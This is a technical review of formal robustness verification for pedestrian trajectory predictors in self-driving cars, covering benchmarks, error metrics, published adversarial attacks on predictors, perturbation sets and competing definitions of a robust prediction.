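# Formal robustness verification of pedestrian trajectory predictors in self-driving cars: achievable guarantees and their cost

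## How a self-driving car predicts where a pedestrian will walk

A pedestrian trajectory predictor is a model, almost always a neural network, that takes the recent positions of a pedestrian and the people nearby and returns the positions the pedestrian will probably occupy over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars use these predictions to decide when to slow down and where to steer. The recent positions come from cameras and laser scanners, so they are never exact, and small errors in them can change the prediction a great deal. Formal robustness verification is the attempt to prove that a given predictor's output cannot be wrong by more than a stated amount when the input error stays within a given limit. In this literature, a "proof" can be anything from a mathematical bound that holds for every input in a set to a statistical statement with a confidence level, and these guarantees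 differ in both their strength and the resources they require.

### From the sensors to the brakes

A woman walking along a pavement turns towards the kerb as a car approaches. The car's detector, a network that reads camera images or laser returns, draws a box around her in every frame. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames, and the sequence of their centres is her *track*, the car's record of her past positions. The trajectory predictor uses the track to compute where she will be over the next few seconds. The planner then computes a path and a speed that keep the car clear of everyone's predicted positions, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain of separate modules as the traditional way to build driving software.

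A wrong prediction can cause harm even when the planner works correctly, because the planner acts on the predicted path. In *TRAJRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the case that motivates most of this research. A pedestrian is about to cross, but a slight disturbance of the track makes the predictor output a path that stays on the pavement, so the car keeps its speed. The result is an accident or emergency braking.

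Disturbances to a predictor's input can occur without an attacker. In *Snapshot*, Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) installed a predictor on an automated vehicle, where it took its input from an ordinary detector. At first the predicted paths were inconsistent because the detections were noisy. Adding a little random noise to the positions during training improved the predictions considerably, though the predictor still produced overcautious paths for some people on crossings. These observations are qualitative, but they come from a vehicle on the road rather than a benchmark.

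By 2026, the modules in the chain have partly merged. Guan and colleagues survey many "end-to-end" systems, in which engineers train perception, prediction and planning together to improve the final driving decision, partly because separate modules lose information when they pass it on. These systems often still produce a recognisable prediction. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single decoder that predicts the behaviour of other road users and also generates the car's own path, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Waymo's conference slides, *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), still list "agent predictions" beside driving actions. The input to prediction has changed more than the output, because Waymo's components now exchange learned embeddings (long vectors of numbers without a direct physical meaning) as well as objects. The guarantees in the research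 literature limit the error in a short list of coordinates, so they apply directly to the traditional chain but only partly to the newer designs.

### Eight positions in, twelve out

Researchers have settled on a standard version of the task, which the predictor *Social Graph Mamba* (2026) uses. At 2.5 frames per second, the model receives a pedestrian's last 8 positions (3.2 seconds) and predicts the next 12 (4.8 seconds). A car at 50 km/h travels about 67 metres in those 4.8 seconds. The model also receives the tracks of the pedestrian's neighbours, because people make way for each other and walk in groups. Each track is 8 pairs of coordinates, or 16 numbers, so with N neighbours the predictor is a function from 16(N + 1) numbers to 24.

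The lengths of the observed past and the predicted future are only conventions, and they differ among the large driving datasets. Uhlemann and colleagues list 2 seconds of past and 6 of future for nuScenes, 5 and 6 for Argoverse 2, and 1 and 8 for Waymo's Open Motion dataset.

Pedestrians with the same past track can move differently afterwards. A pedestrian at the kerb may cross or wait, and a model that averages the two paths would place them halfway across the lane, where they are unlikely to stop. Most current predictors therefore output several distinct futures, called *modes*, or draw random samples from a distribution over paths.

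Two numbers measure how good a path is. Both compare it with the *ground truth*, the path the pedestrian in fact took, which researchers have for recorded data and a moving car does not. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true position, averaged over all T time steps:

ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖predicted positionₜ − true positionₜ‖

The final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last step alone. Suppose there are only three future steps and the woman crosses at half a metre per step, so she is 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres from the kerb. A prediction that leaves her standing at the kerb is wrong by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres, so its ADE is 1.0 m and its FDE is 1.5 m. A prediction that has her cross at the right speed but drift sideways by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres has an ADE of 0.2 m and an FDE of 0.3 m.

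Suppose the predictor now draws 20 paths, of which 19 keep her at the kerb and one has her cross with the sideways drift. The usual score, best-of-20, counts only the path closest to the ground truth. The predictor therefore scores errors of 0.2 m and 0.3 m, an excellent result, even though 19 of the 20 paths it gave the planner wrongly kept her at the kerb. *Social Graph Mamba* calls this procedure "oracle selection". *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) objects that a system that must act on the prediction cannot pick the closest path after seeing what happened.

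Best-of-20 scoring, which counts only the closest of 20 predicted paths, overstates how accurate the models are when they can predict only one. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) tested five well-known networks with a single path per pedestrian, because planners usually work with one prediction per person. AgentFormer, which had the best best-of-20 results of the five (0.233 m ADE and 0.393 m FDE), fell to second last. None of the networks beat a rule that extends the pedestrian's latest velocity in a straight line, which scored 0.52 m ADE and 1.141 m FDE. Much of the gap came from pedestrians who were standing still but were predicted to move.

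Some neural predictors do beat the straight-line rule. On pedestrians in real traffic, the Snapshot network, which also takes map data as input, reached an ADE of 0.567 m with a single path, against 0.793 m for the rule. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports single-path errors of 0.29 m and 0.51 m on the older benchmark. However, its predictor rounds off sharp turns, which matters because a turn towards the road is the most important movement for a car to predict.

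### The datasets and the predictors

The older benchmark, ETH/UCY, is a pair of datasets with five scenes (ETH, Hotel, Univ, Zara1 and Zara2) and positions in metres. Researchers train on four scenes and test on the fifth, in rotation. The benchmark is small, with 1,536 tracked pedestrians in total according to *EgoTraj* (2026). The Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD) consists of 60 recordings from above a university campus, according to *Encore* (2026), and covers cyclists, skateboarders and cars as well as pedestrians. Errors on SDD are measured in pixels, so an error of 6 there can't be compared with an error of 0.2 on ETH/UCY without the scale of the image. TrajNet++ fixes the data split and preprocessing for ETH, UCY and a third dataset, WildTrack. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) uses TrajNet++ with 9 past positions instead of 8.

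ETH/UCY and SDD mostly show people away from traffic, as Uhlemann and colleagues point out in *Snapshot*. The ETH scene, for example, is the entrance of a building in winter. *ACME* (2026) tested six predictors trained on ETH/UCY on newly recorded data and found that ADE rose by about 0.1 m and FDE by about 0.15 m on average. A guarantee for a track from one of these datasets covers a person on a campus path or in front of a building, and does not show that similar figures would hold at a kerb.

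Five predictors recur in the verification work on pedestrians. The errors below are best-of-20 averages over the five ETH/UCY scenes. The figures for AgentFormer come from the 2023 comparison by Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, those for Trajectron++ from *AGMA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and those for the other three predictors from *ART* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

| Predictor | Year | How it arrives at a path | ADE / FDE (m) |
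|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2020 | Treats people as nodes of a graph and reads their tracks step by step with a recurrent network | 0.37 / 0.65 |
| AgentFormer | 2021 | Transformer whose attention runs across people and time steps together | 0.23 / 0.39 |
| MemoNet | 2022 | Stores past tracks from training with the intentions behind them, and looks up similar ones | 0.21 / 0.35 |
| MID | 2022 | Diffusion model: starts from a vague walkable region and removes noise until a path remains | 0.21 / 0.38 |
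| EqMotion | 2023 | Equivariant network: if the scene is rotated or shifted, the prediction rotates or shifts with it | 0.21 / 0.35 |

Differences of a few centimetres in such a table deserve little weight, because papers report different errors for the same model. The ADE of Trajectron++ is 0.27 m in the 2023 comparison, 0.29 m in *TRAJRS* (on a random subset of 500 samples) and 0.37 m in *AGMA*.

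All five are old by the standards of 2026, and newer predictors are built differently. *Social Graph Mamba* and the Bi-Mamba predictor build on Mamba, a sequence model that carries a compact running state from step to step. *TIGFlow-GRPO* (2026) uses flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise gradually into a plausible path. It then tunes the network with rewards for paths that respect the map and other people. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews predictors built on language models, which can use traffic rules and common sense but have trouble producing predictions fast enough.

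These developments have improved accuracy on the benchmark only a little. ART reaches an ADE of 0.20 m and AGMA 0.18 m, against 0.21 m for MemoNet four years earlier, so the verified predictors are not too inaccurate to stand in for current ones. Predictors vary widely in size, which strongly affects how much computation an exact proof needs. MemoNet has 10.7 million parameters and MID 9.0 million, while ART has 1.0 million and Snapshot 140,000.

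### Testing, attacking and verifying

All the error figures so far come from testing the predictor on recorded tracks and comparing its output with where the pedestrians actually walked. Each figure is an average over those tracks and gives no guarantee about a track that differs from a recorded one by even three centimetres.

An attacker limits how far each position in a pedestrian's recorded track may move, then searches within that limit for the shift that increases the prediction error most. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest, takes a step that way, moves any position that has left the permitted range back to its edge, and repeats. If the attack succeeds, the input it finds proves that the predictor is not robust within that limit. If it fails, either no such input exists or the search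 got stuck before finding one.

The second possibility does occur. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*TRAJPAC*, 2023) analysed four of the predictors above with a sampling-based tool, TrajPAC, and ran PGD against two of them for comparison. TrajPAC found bad inputs in some cases where PGD had found none. Similarly, Bahari and colleagues note that defences which seemed to make models robust have later failed against stronger attacks.

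Verification must cover every input in the permitted set. Testing them one by one is impossible, because positions vary continuously and the set is infinite. Even testing only the lowest and highest permitted value of each coordinate would take 2¹⁶ (65,536) combinations for one pedestrian and 2⁸⁰ (roughly 10²⁴) for a pedestrian with four neighbours. It could also miss the worst input, which may lie between those values. A verifier therefore works with the set as a whole and derives an upper bound on the error that any input in it can cause. Someone must first decide which shifts belong in the set and what the error should be measured against.

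Verification has three possible outcomes. Suppose the acceptable limit on ADE is 1 metre. If the verifier's upper bound is 0.8 m, no permitted input can exceed the limit, and the property is *proved*. If some permitted input yields an error of 1.1 m, the property is *refuted*, and anyone can confirm this by running that input through the predictor. If the upper bound is 1.3 m but the worst input found so far yields only 0.9 m, the result is *unknown*. The predictor may be safe and the bound too loose, or there may be an undiscovered input that exceeds the limit. A tighter bound or a longer search may settle the question, but either usually requires more computation.

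TrajPAC reports these verdicts as YES, NO and UNKNOWN, but its YES is weaker than a proof. A YES gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which holds with a chosen confidence for all but a small fraction of randomly drawn inputs. Zhang and colleagues set the confidence at 99 per cent and the fraction at 1 per cent, so the permitted set could still contain a bad input after a YES. PGD found no bad inputs in any case marked YES or UNKNOWN.

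## Which input errors a guarantee is meant to cover

A pedestrian's track can be wrong because of errors in the car's sensors and software or because of a deliberate attack. Sensor and software errors happen routinely. For example, the detector draws its box a few centimetres too far left in one frame and too far right in the next, or the tracker loses a person for half a second. An attacker might tamper with the data inside the car, or move in a way that causes a wrong prediction. In that last case the track is accurate, but it differs slightly from the track of an ordinary person making the same journey.

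A guarantee that covers every track in a permitted set holds regardless of why the points moved, but the cause matters when choosing the set. Noise can be large and can produce tracks that no human body could follow, but it isn't aimed at the predictor's weaknesses. A person walking in front of the car can deliberately exploit those weaknesses, but only through physically possible movements.

### How much a few centimetres can do

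Even a very simple predictor amplifies small errors. Take the straight-line rule, which extends the pedestrian's latest velocity. If p₀ is the last recorded position and p₋₁ the one before it, the rule's prediction 12 steps ahead is

p₀ + 12 · (p₀ − p₋₁) = 13p₀ − 12p₋₁

Suppose the last position is 3 cm too close to the road and the one before it is 3 cm too far from it. The predicted position then moves 13 × 3 + 12 × 3 = 75 cm towards the road. A neural network can reduce this effect by using the earlier positions, or it can introduce other weaknesses.

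In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) tested six pedestrian predictors against small changes to their input. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter one person's track by up to 0.2 m per coordinate until that person's predicted path collided with a neighbour's. They counted a collision when two predicted positions were less than 0.2 m apart. The attack raised the share of predictions containing a collision from 7–16 per cent to 59–90 per cent, depending on the predictor, with an average shift per point of only 3 to 11 cm.

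The choice of target explains much of this success. An attack that pulled the person towards all neighbours at all future moments produced collisions in 45 per cent of cases on one predictor, D-Pool, with an average shift of 18 cm. An attack that selected the easiest neighbour and moment to hit reached 88 per cent with a shift of 4 cm. Random noise of about 20 cm per point raised D-Pool's collision rate only from 7 to 18 per cent. A worst-case bound therefore greatly overstates the usual effect of ordinary noise, and testing with random noise reveals little about a predictor's vulnerability to attack.

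An attacker may not need access to the car's own network. Saadatnejad and colleagues computed altered tracks for one predictor and fed them to others, which predicted collisions in 41 to 88 per cent of cases. A hand-written model with an explicit rule against collisions predicted them in about 1 per cent, although such models are less accurate.

These results are from 2021, and none of the six networks is among the five that recur in verification work. A predicted collision between two pedestrians is also quite different from an accident with a car. A later test by Bahari and colleagues used EqMotion, one of the five, and measured final displacement error (FDE) instead. On part of TrajNet++, a PGD attack raised the FDE from 1.12 m to 1.73 m while changing the track by no more than 0.1 m in total. A stronger attack might raise it further.

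### Attacks that someone could carry out

Most other attack research concerns vehicles, and the attacker drives another car along a carefully chosen path. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested three predictors on 100 scenes from each of three driving datasets. Shifting the attacker's path by up to 1 m raised the ADE by 167 per cent and the FDE by 150 per cent on average. On one dataset, shifts of up to 0.2 m still raised the two errors by 86 and 80 per cent. In one scene, shifts of up to 0.5 m made a car driving straight appear to be changing lanes. The self-driving car's planning logic then called for braking at 12 m/s², harder than its software permits in normal driving.

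Zhang and colleagues had limited speed and acceleration to the range typical of each dataset. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) objected in *AdvDO* that these limits could allow paths a real car couldn't drive, because recorded accelerations in nuScenes exceed 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. When they reran the attack with realistic limits, it almost stopped working. AgentFormer's ADE rose from 1.83 m without an attack to 1.88 m, instead of 2.34 m.

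But this attack was also weak. Cao and colleagues then searched over acceleration and steering instead of positions, so that a car could drive every path they considered, and raised the error to 3.39 m. In simulation, a car with a simple rule-based planner collided in 26 of 150 scenes when it followed a single six-second plan, and in 12 when it replanned every half second.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, separated the effects of these restrictions. Their data came from a driving simulator in which 16 people made 1,024 left turns across the path of an oncoming automated car. They tested the predictor Trajectron++ and allowed the attack to shift the past positions by up to 0.9 m.

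| Attack on the turning car's track | ADE (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Positions moved freely | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| Positions moved within dataset limits, as in the 2022 attack | 3.073 | 49.4 |
| Acceleration and steering changed | 1.030 | 1.7 |
| Acceleration and steering changed, future path also restricted | 0.250 | 0.9 |

Schumann and colleagues added the last restriction, keeping the car's future path close to the original one, because a car that has swerved to the right may no longer be able to complete the left turn in the recording. If the predictor correctly expects it to miss the turn, a comparison with the recorded path counts this as an error.

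In this experiment, most of the apparent weakness came from tracks that no car could drive. Physical limits therefore make an attack test more meaningful, but they don't make the predictor safe, because drivable attacks can also cause large errors. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) reports drivable attacks on recordings from German roundabouts. With a limit of only 0.25 m, the ADE of Trajectron++ rose from 0.116 m to 4.989 m, while that of another predictor, ADAPT, rose from 0.537 m to 0.655 m.

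The 2025 experiments also included an attack that robustness guarantees of this kind would not protect against. The turning car is heading for a collision, but the attack keeps the prediction close to the one for the original, harmless path. More than 70 per cent of the altered paths led to a collision that the predictor did not predict, and with the drivable version of the attack, the largest shift in the past track averaged 5 to 7 cm. A proof that small input changes barely affect the output could be valid and still not rule out the collision, because the danger comes from what the other driver does next.

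Physical limits rule out fewer input errors for pedestrians than the vehicle results suggest, because the pedestrian benchmarks sample positions so rarely. If one point is r too far forward, the next r too far back and the next r too far forward again, the track implies an acceleration of 4r/Δt², where Δt is the time between positions. With r = 3 cm and the usual 0.4 seconds, that is 0.75 m/s², which a walker can easily produce. The same errors at the simulator's 0.1-second interval would require 12 m/s². At 20 cm, the limit in the 2021 pedestrian attack, they would require 5 m/s² even at 0.4 seconds, which is implausible for someone strolling. When Saadatnejad and colleagues smoothed the altered tracks before prediction, D-Pool's collision rate fell from 88 to 62 per cent, but it rose to 72 per cent when the attack took the smoothing into account.

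The permitted set should still include some movements that a person couldn't make, because a detector's box can jump by 20 cm while the person stands still. A set limited to walkable tracks covers what an attacker in the street could do but leaves out such sensor errors.

### Two ways to draw the permitted set

The verification papers on pedestrians avoid the question of physics and simply permit every track close enough to the recorded one. They differ in how they measure closeness. Write δ₁, …, δ_d for the changes to the d coordinates of the input. An *L-infinity ball* of radius r contains every input whose coordinates each change by at most r:

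max |δᵢ| ≤ r

An *L2 ball* of radius R limits the total change, combined as in Pythagoras's theorem:

√(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²) ≤ R

In their TrajPAC experiments, Zhang and colleagues use an L-infinity ball with r = 0.03 m. Bahari and colleagues use an L2 ball with R = 0.1 m. The two radii are not directly comparable because the norms differ.

Neither the L2 ball nor the L-infinity ball contains the other. If all d coordinates change by r, the L2 norm of the change is r√d. For one track of 8 positions, or 16 coordinates, a change of 0.03 m in every coordinate therefore has an L2 norm of 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 m, which is outside the L2 ball of radius 0.1 m. Over 9 positions, or 18 coordinates, an evenly spread error can be at most 0.1/√18 ≈ 0.024 m per coordinate to stay within that radius. But the L2 ball also allows one coordinate to be wrong by the full 0.1 m if all the others are exact, and the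 L-infinity ball does not.

Random errors rarely fall near the corners of the L-infinity ball. If each of the 16 errors is random and uniform between −3 and 3 cm, their L2 norm is typically about 7 cm, well inside the L2 ball. An attacker, however, can deliberately choose errors at the corners.

For the straight-line rule, the worst case in each set can be calculated exactly. The L-infinity ball allows the final prediction to move by 0.75 m along either axis, or 1.06 m diagonally. The L2 ball allows 0.1 × √(13² + 12²) ≈ 1.77 m, because all of the permitted change can go into the last two positions. Neural predictors also depend heavily on the end of the track. Saadatnejad and colleagues found that noise on the last position changed the output most, and in TrajPAC's analysis of individual tracks, the most influential positions also tended to be recent. An L2 guarantee therefore has to cover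 errors concentrated in the positions that affect the prediction most, even though its average allowance per coordinate is smaller.

The sets also differ in whose track may be wrong. TrajPAC allows an error of up to r in every coordinate of the neighbours' tracks as well as the pedestrian's. With four neighbours there are 80 coordinates, and the largest change has an L2 norm of 0.27 m. Predictors differ in which neighbours affect them most. On one track from the Zara2 scene, MemoNet was most sensitive to two people walking towards the pedestrian, and Trajectron++ to two people walking away.

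In their main experiments, Bahari and colleagues certify against errors in the track of the pedestrian being predicted and treat the neighbours' tracks as exact. They also tested a version in which all the tracks may contain errors. At the same accuracy, the guaranteed region around the final position grew from 0.99 m to 1.21 m, measured from centre to corner. The 1.21 m figure is more relevant for a car because the same detector and tracker produce all the tracks.

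### How large real tracking errors are

Saadatnejad and colleagues chose their 0.2 m limit because, according to two papers from 2020 and 2021, good methods for locating people from camera images had an average error of more than 0.2 m per frame. If the nine positions of a track have an average error of 0.2 m, the L2 norm of the error over the whole track is at least 0.2 × √9 = 0.6 m, six times the radius that Bahari and colleagues certify. A position that is off by 0.2 m is off by at least 0.14 m in one coordinate, nearly five times TrajPAC's limit.

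This comparison is rough because the figure is second-hand, several years old, and based on locating people in single frames. A laser scanner measures distance directly and may do better, and a tracker can average out some of the jitter. Part of the error may be a constant offset that moves the whole track, which does much less harm than the same error in one position. Still, the gap is wide enough that a guarantee at today's radii probably covers a car's position errors only when they are smaller than usual.

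Neither radius comes from a measurement of tracking error. Zhang and colleagues call 0.03 m "an empirical value" and chose it because it is small but already affects the predictions noticeably. The choice of radius can change the verification result. For MemoNet on one track from Zara1, with 1 m as the largest acceptable error, TrajPAC's upper bound was 0.98 m at a radius of 0.03 m, and the answer was YES. The bound rose to 1.12 m at a radius of 0.05 m and to 1.49 m at 0.1 m, where TrajPAC found a real counterexample.

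Bahari and colleagues leave the choice of radius to the application's developer. They ran a standard detector and tracker on nuScenes and passed the resulting tracks to a predictor, whose output shifted a long way in the examples they show. Those examples show that real noise can matter, but not how often it exceeds 0.1 m. In a separate simulation, a robot moving through a crowd collided in 13 per cent of runs with clean input and in 21 per cent with added noise of size 0.2.

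### Errors that are not small shifts

Both sets describe tracks in which every point is present but slightly displaced, and trackers also fail in other ways. The table shows which of a range of errors in a nine-position track fall within each set at the radii above.

| Input error | L-infinity, 0.03 m, all tracks | L2, 0.1 m, one track |
|---|---|---|
| Whole track shifted along one axis | Covered up to 3 cm | Covered up to 3.3 cm |
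| One coordinate wrong by 8 cm, the rest exact | Not covered | Covered |
| Every coordinate wrong by 3 cm | Covered | Not covered |
| Zigzag of 2 cm in every coordinate | Covered | Covered |
| Missed detection, previous position repeated | Not covered at walking pace | Not covered at walking pace |
| Two people's identities swapped | Not covered | Not covered |
| One neighbour's coordinates all wrong by 2 cm | Covered | Covered only if all tracks may vary |
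| Error in the map | Not covered | Not covered |

A shifted track is the mildest of these errors. EqMotion, for instance, shifts its prediction by the same amount as the entire scene, so a 10 cm offset moves the prediction by only 10 cm, even though an offset that large lies far outside both sets.

Missed detections are more serious because the tracker has to fill in the missing position, which can introduce more than a small error. If it repeats the previous position, a woman walking half a metre per step appears to have stopped, and the error is half a metre. Interpolating between the neighbouring positions gives the exact position if she walks straight on at a steady pace, but if she turns through a right angle towards the road at the missing point, the result is wrong by 25 cm in each coordinate. The guarantee then does not apply just when the car most needs a good prediction. If she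 is never detected, there is no track to verify.

When a tracker swaps the identities of two pedestrians, each recorded track jumps by about half a metre even if they are walking shoulder to shoulder. A verifier could check a few possible identity assignments by treating each as a separate input with its own ball around it, but the number of combinations grows quickly in a crowd.

Map errors fall outside the guarantees for a different reason. Both papers define the predictor as a function of tracks alone, so a missing crossing or a misplaced kerb cannot appear in its input. A guarantee for a predictor that also reads a map would need a second permitted set, for the map. The map is still useful, because in the 2022 vehicle tests by Zhang and colleagues, the version of Trajectron++ with a map had a 31 per cent lower ADE under attack than the version without one.

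## What counts as a robust prediction

The permitted set determines which tracks a guarantee covers, but the guarantee must also state what the predictor's output has to do on all of them. Researchers have proposed several such conditions, and the same predictor can meet one and fail another.

### Why positions need a different definition from labels

Most robustness research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. A classifier that labels a photograph "pedestrian" is robust for that photograph if it gives every image in the permitted set the same label. This condition is reasonable because a label doesn't change gradually but stays the same until another category's score overtakes it.

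Predicted positions change gradually, so if the last point of a track moves by 1 cm, a sensible prediction moves a little too. A predictor could return exactly the same path for every permitted track only if it ignored small movements entirely. Sorting the paths into "crosses" and "waits" would allow the definition of robustness used for classifiers to apply again, but a path ending 1 cm short of the kerb and one ending 1 cm past it would then count as opposite predictions.

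A definition of robustness for predicted positions must allow some change in the output. It needs a distance D between two paths and a safety threshold s, the largest acceptable distance. It also needs a reference path to measure from, and definitions differ mainly in which path they use.

### The reference path

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the existing definitions for classifiers by what they compare the model's answer to an altered input with: the model's answer to the original input, the correct answer to the original input, or the correct answer to the altered input. These three are the same if the model was right about the original input and small changes never alter the correct answer, but neither assumption is safe when predicting pedestrian trajectories.

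In TrajPAC, Zhang and colleagues defined robustness for pedestrian predictors using the ground truth and the model's own answer as references. Write X̂ for the recorded tracks of the pedestrian and the neighbours, g(X) for the set of paths the predictor can output for tracks X, and Y* for the ground truth. The predictor is *label-robust* at X̂ if

D(Y, Y*) ≤ s for every permitted X and every Y in g(X)

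It is *purely robust* at X̂ if every permitted X and every Y in g(X) have a matching path Ŷ in g(X̂), the set of predictions for the unaltered tracks, such that

D(Y, Ŷ) ≤ s

Label robustness limits how far the prediction can be from the true trajectory when the input is perturbed, and pure robustness limits how far it can move from the original prediction. Zhang and colleagues use the average displacement error (ADE) as the distance D in both definitions.

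For a predictor with a single output, an inequality connects the two definitions. The error on an altered track is at most the error on the original track plus the distance the prediction moved. If the original error is at most 0.5 m and the prediction moves by at most 0.5 m, the predictor is label-robust with s = 1 m. A moving car can compute only how far the prediction moves, because it doesn't know the ground truth.

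Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use the model's own prediction as the reference for this reason. Their work isn't about trajectories, but their condition is pure robustness for a model with one numerical output. They also object to measuring a guarantee from a base model's output when the system in use runs a smoothed version of that model, because the guarantee is then centred on the wrong prediction.

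Zhang and colleagues returned to the ground truth in TrajRS. Their "robustness for all possible predictions" is label robustness with an L2 ball around each track. Their "robustness for the optimal prediction" applies only to the output closest to the ground truth:

min D(Y, Y*) ≤ s for every permitted X, with the minimum over all Y in g(X)

They added this version because many predictors are designed to output futures in different directions, and a threshold covering all of them would have to be very large. TrajRS certifies both properties by adding random noise to the input. The certified radius limits the combined change to all tracks, so with four neighbours and equal errors, the guarantee covers an error in each of the five tracks of at most 1/√5, or about 45 per cent, of that radius.

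Bahari and colleagues do without a threshold. For each output coordinate j of their smoothed predictor f, they compute a lower and an upper bound:

LBⱼ ≤ fⱼ(X) ≤ UBⱼ for every permitted X

Together the bounds form a box around each predicted position, and a planner could check whether the box reaches the road. The box is certain to contain the network's output, but the pedestrian may walk outside it. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several regions, one per mode, which contain the output with a stated probability.

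### Three cases that separate the definitions

The table applies these definitions to a predictor that is stable but wrong, one that is right in only one of 20 samples, and one that changes its prediction because the pedestrian has actually turned.

| Definition | Needs ground truth | Stable but wrong | Right in 1 of 20 | Follows a real turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label robustness; robustness for all possible predictions | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails, wrongly |
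| Robustness for the optimal prediction | Yes | Fails | Passes | Passes only if one path keeps the old course |
| Pure robustness | No | Passes | Passes | Fails, wrongly |
| Bounded output region | No | Small box in the wrong place | One box per mode, without showing which is right | Large box |

A predictor can be robust but inaccurate. Suppose it always expects people to stay at their last recorded position. If a woman starts crossing at half a metre per step, the prediction is wrong by 6 m after 12 steps, and the average displacement error (ADE) is 3.25 m. Yet errors of 3 cm per coordinate in the recorded position move the prediction by only about 4 cm, so the predictor easily passes a test that measures only robustness.

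This also happens with real networks, in a milder form. MemoNet was purely robust but not label-robust on two of the three tracks that Zhang and colleagues took from the Univ scene. A pure guarantee therefore has to come with separate evidence that the predictor is accurate on clean tracks.

For a woman who crosses the road, the predictor in the earlier example draws 19 paths that stay at the kerb and one that crosses. It is robust for the optimal prediction as long as one accurate crossing path remains after every permitted change, however wrong the other 19 are.

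The published TrajPAC results share this weakness because the experiments use the best-of-20 ADE instead of the standard ADE. A YES for label robustness means at least one of 20 predicted paths stays within 1 m of the ground truth, subject to the statistical qualifications of a PAC guarantee.

Random spread alone can improve a best-of-20 score. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) rotated the straight-line rule's predictions by random angles with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, using no information about where anyone was going. The ADE fell from 0.39 m for the single line to 0.28 m for the best of 20, better than the 0.32 m of Social GAN, a neural network of the time.

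Pure robustness has a different weakness. It requires every path predicted from the altered track to lie near some original path, but it allows original paths to disappear. If a disturbance removes the one crossing path and leaves 20 paths that stay at the kerb, the predictor still passes because each remaining path is close to an original one.

TrajPAC's sampling procedure checks a stricter condition, in which it draws the original path at random. It tolerates failures in 1 per cent of draws, so if a path that has a one-in-20 chance of being drawn disappears in more than a fifth of the permitted set, the procedure should detect the loss. A loss confined to a small part of the set could still go unnoticed.

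The phrase "every Y in g(X)" is also a problem for predictors that sample paths from a normal distribution with no cut-off, because every path is then possible, however improbable. Under a literal reading, these predictors fail label robustness at any threshold and always satisfy pure robustness, since a matching path always exists. Only a probabilistic version of the definitions is meaningful for them.

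The trajectory a prediction should be compared with depends on why the observed track changed. If the detector misplaces the pedestrian by 3 cm, their real path is unaffected and the recorded ground truth remains correct. But if the pedestrian actually moved differently, their future path may have changed too.

Suppose a pedestrian walks along the pavement at 1.25 m/s and turns at a right angle towards the road 24 milliseconds before the car records her last position. That position is 3 cm off her straight path in each coordinate, so the track lies within TrajPAC's permitted set. After 4.8 seconds she is about 8.5 m from where she would have been on the straight path. No predictor could recognise the turn from a 3 cm difference. But with a radius of 20 cm, the permitted set includes turns that began 0.16 seconds before the last recorded position, and a predictor that reacted correctly to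 one of them would not count as robust under either of TrajPAC's definitions.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) raises the same objection to the corresponding definition for classifiers, which can make even a model that is always correct appear vulnerable. Diochnos and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output with the correct answer for the altered input. For pedestrians, nobody knows that answer, because the recording contains only one future. Schumann and colleagues restricted the future path in their vehicle attacks. This works for one attack at a time, but a verifier would need a plausible future for every track in an infinite set.

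### How large an error is acceptable

The threshold s decides whether a given bound counts as a pass, and the published values vary widely.

| Definition | s on ETH/UCY | s on SDD |
|---|---|---|
| Pure robustness (TrajPAC) | 0.5 m | 50 pixels |
| Label robustness (TrajPAC) | 1 m | 50 pixels |
| Robustness for the optimal prediction (TrajRS) | 2 m | 50 pixels |
| Robustness for all possible predictions (TrajRS) | 2–5 m | 40–70 pixels |

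Neither paper derives these numbers from what a car needs to stop or steer clear. The TrajRS thresholds are generous compared with ordinary errors. The four unsmoothed predictors have best-of-20 ADEs of 0.21 to 0.29 m on ETH/UCY, so a 2 m threshold allows errors seven to ten times as large. Zhang and colleagues report that changing s did not affect the robustness-accuracy trade-off they observed, but this doesn't show which value of s would be safe.

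Larger thresholds make certification possible for more predictors. On one track from the Hotel scene, TrajRS could not certify all possible predictions of AgentFormer or MemoNet at 2 m, but it could at 3 m. A 5 m threshold is very weak. The predictor that expects the crossing woman to stay at the kerb has an ADE of 3.25 m and would pass.

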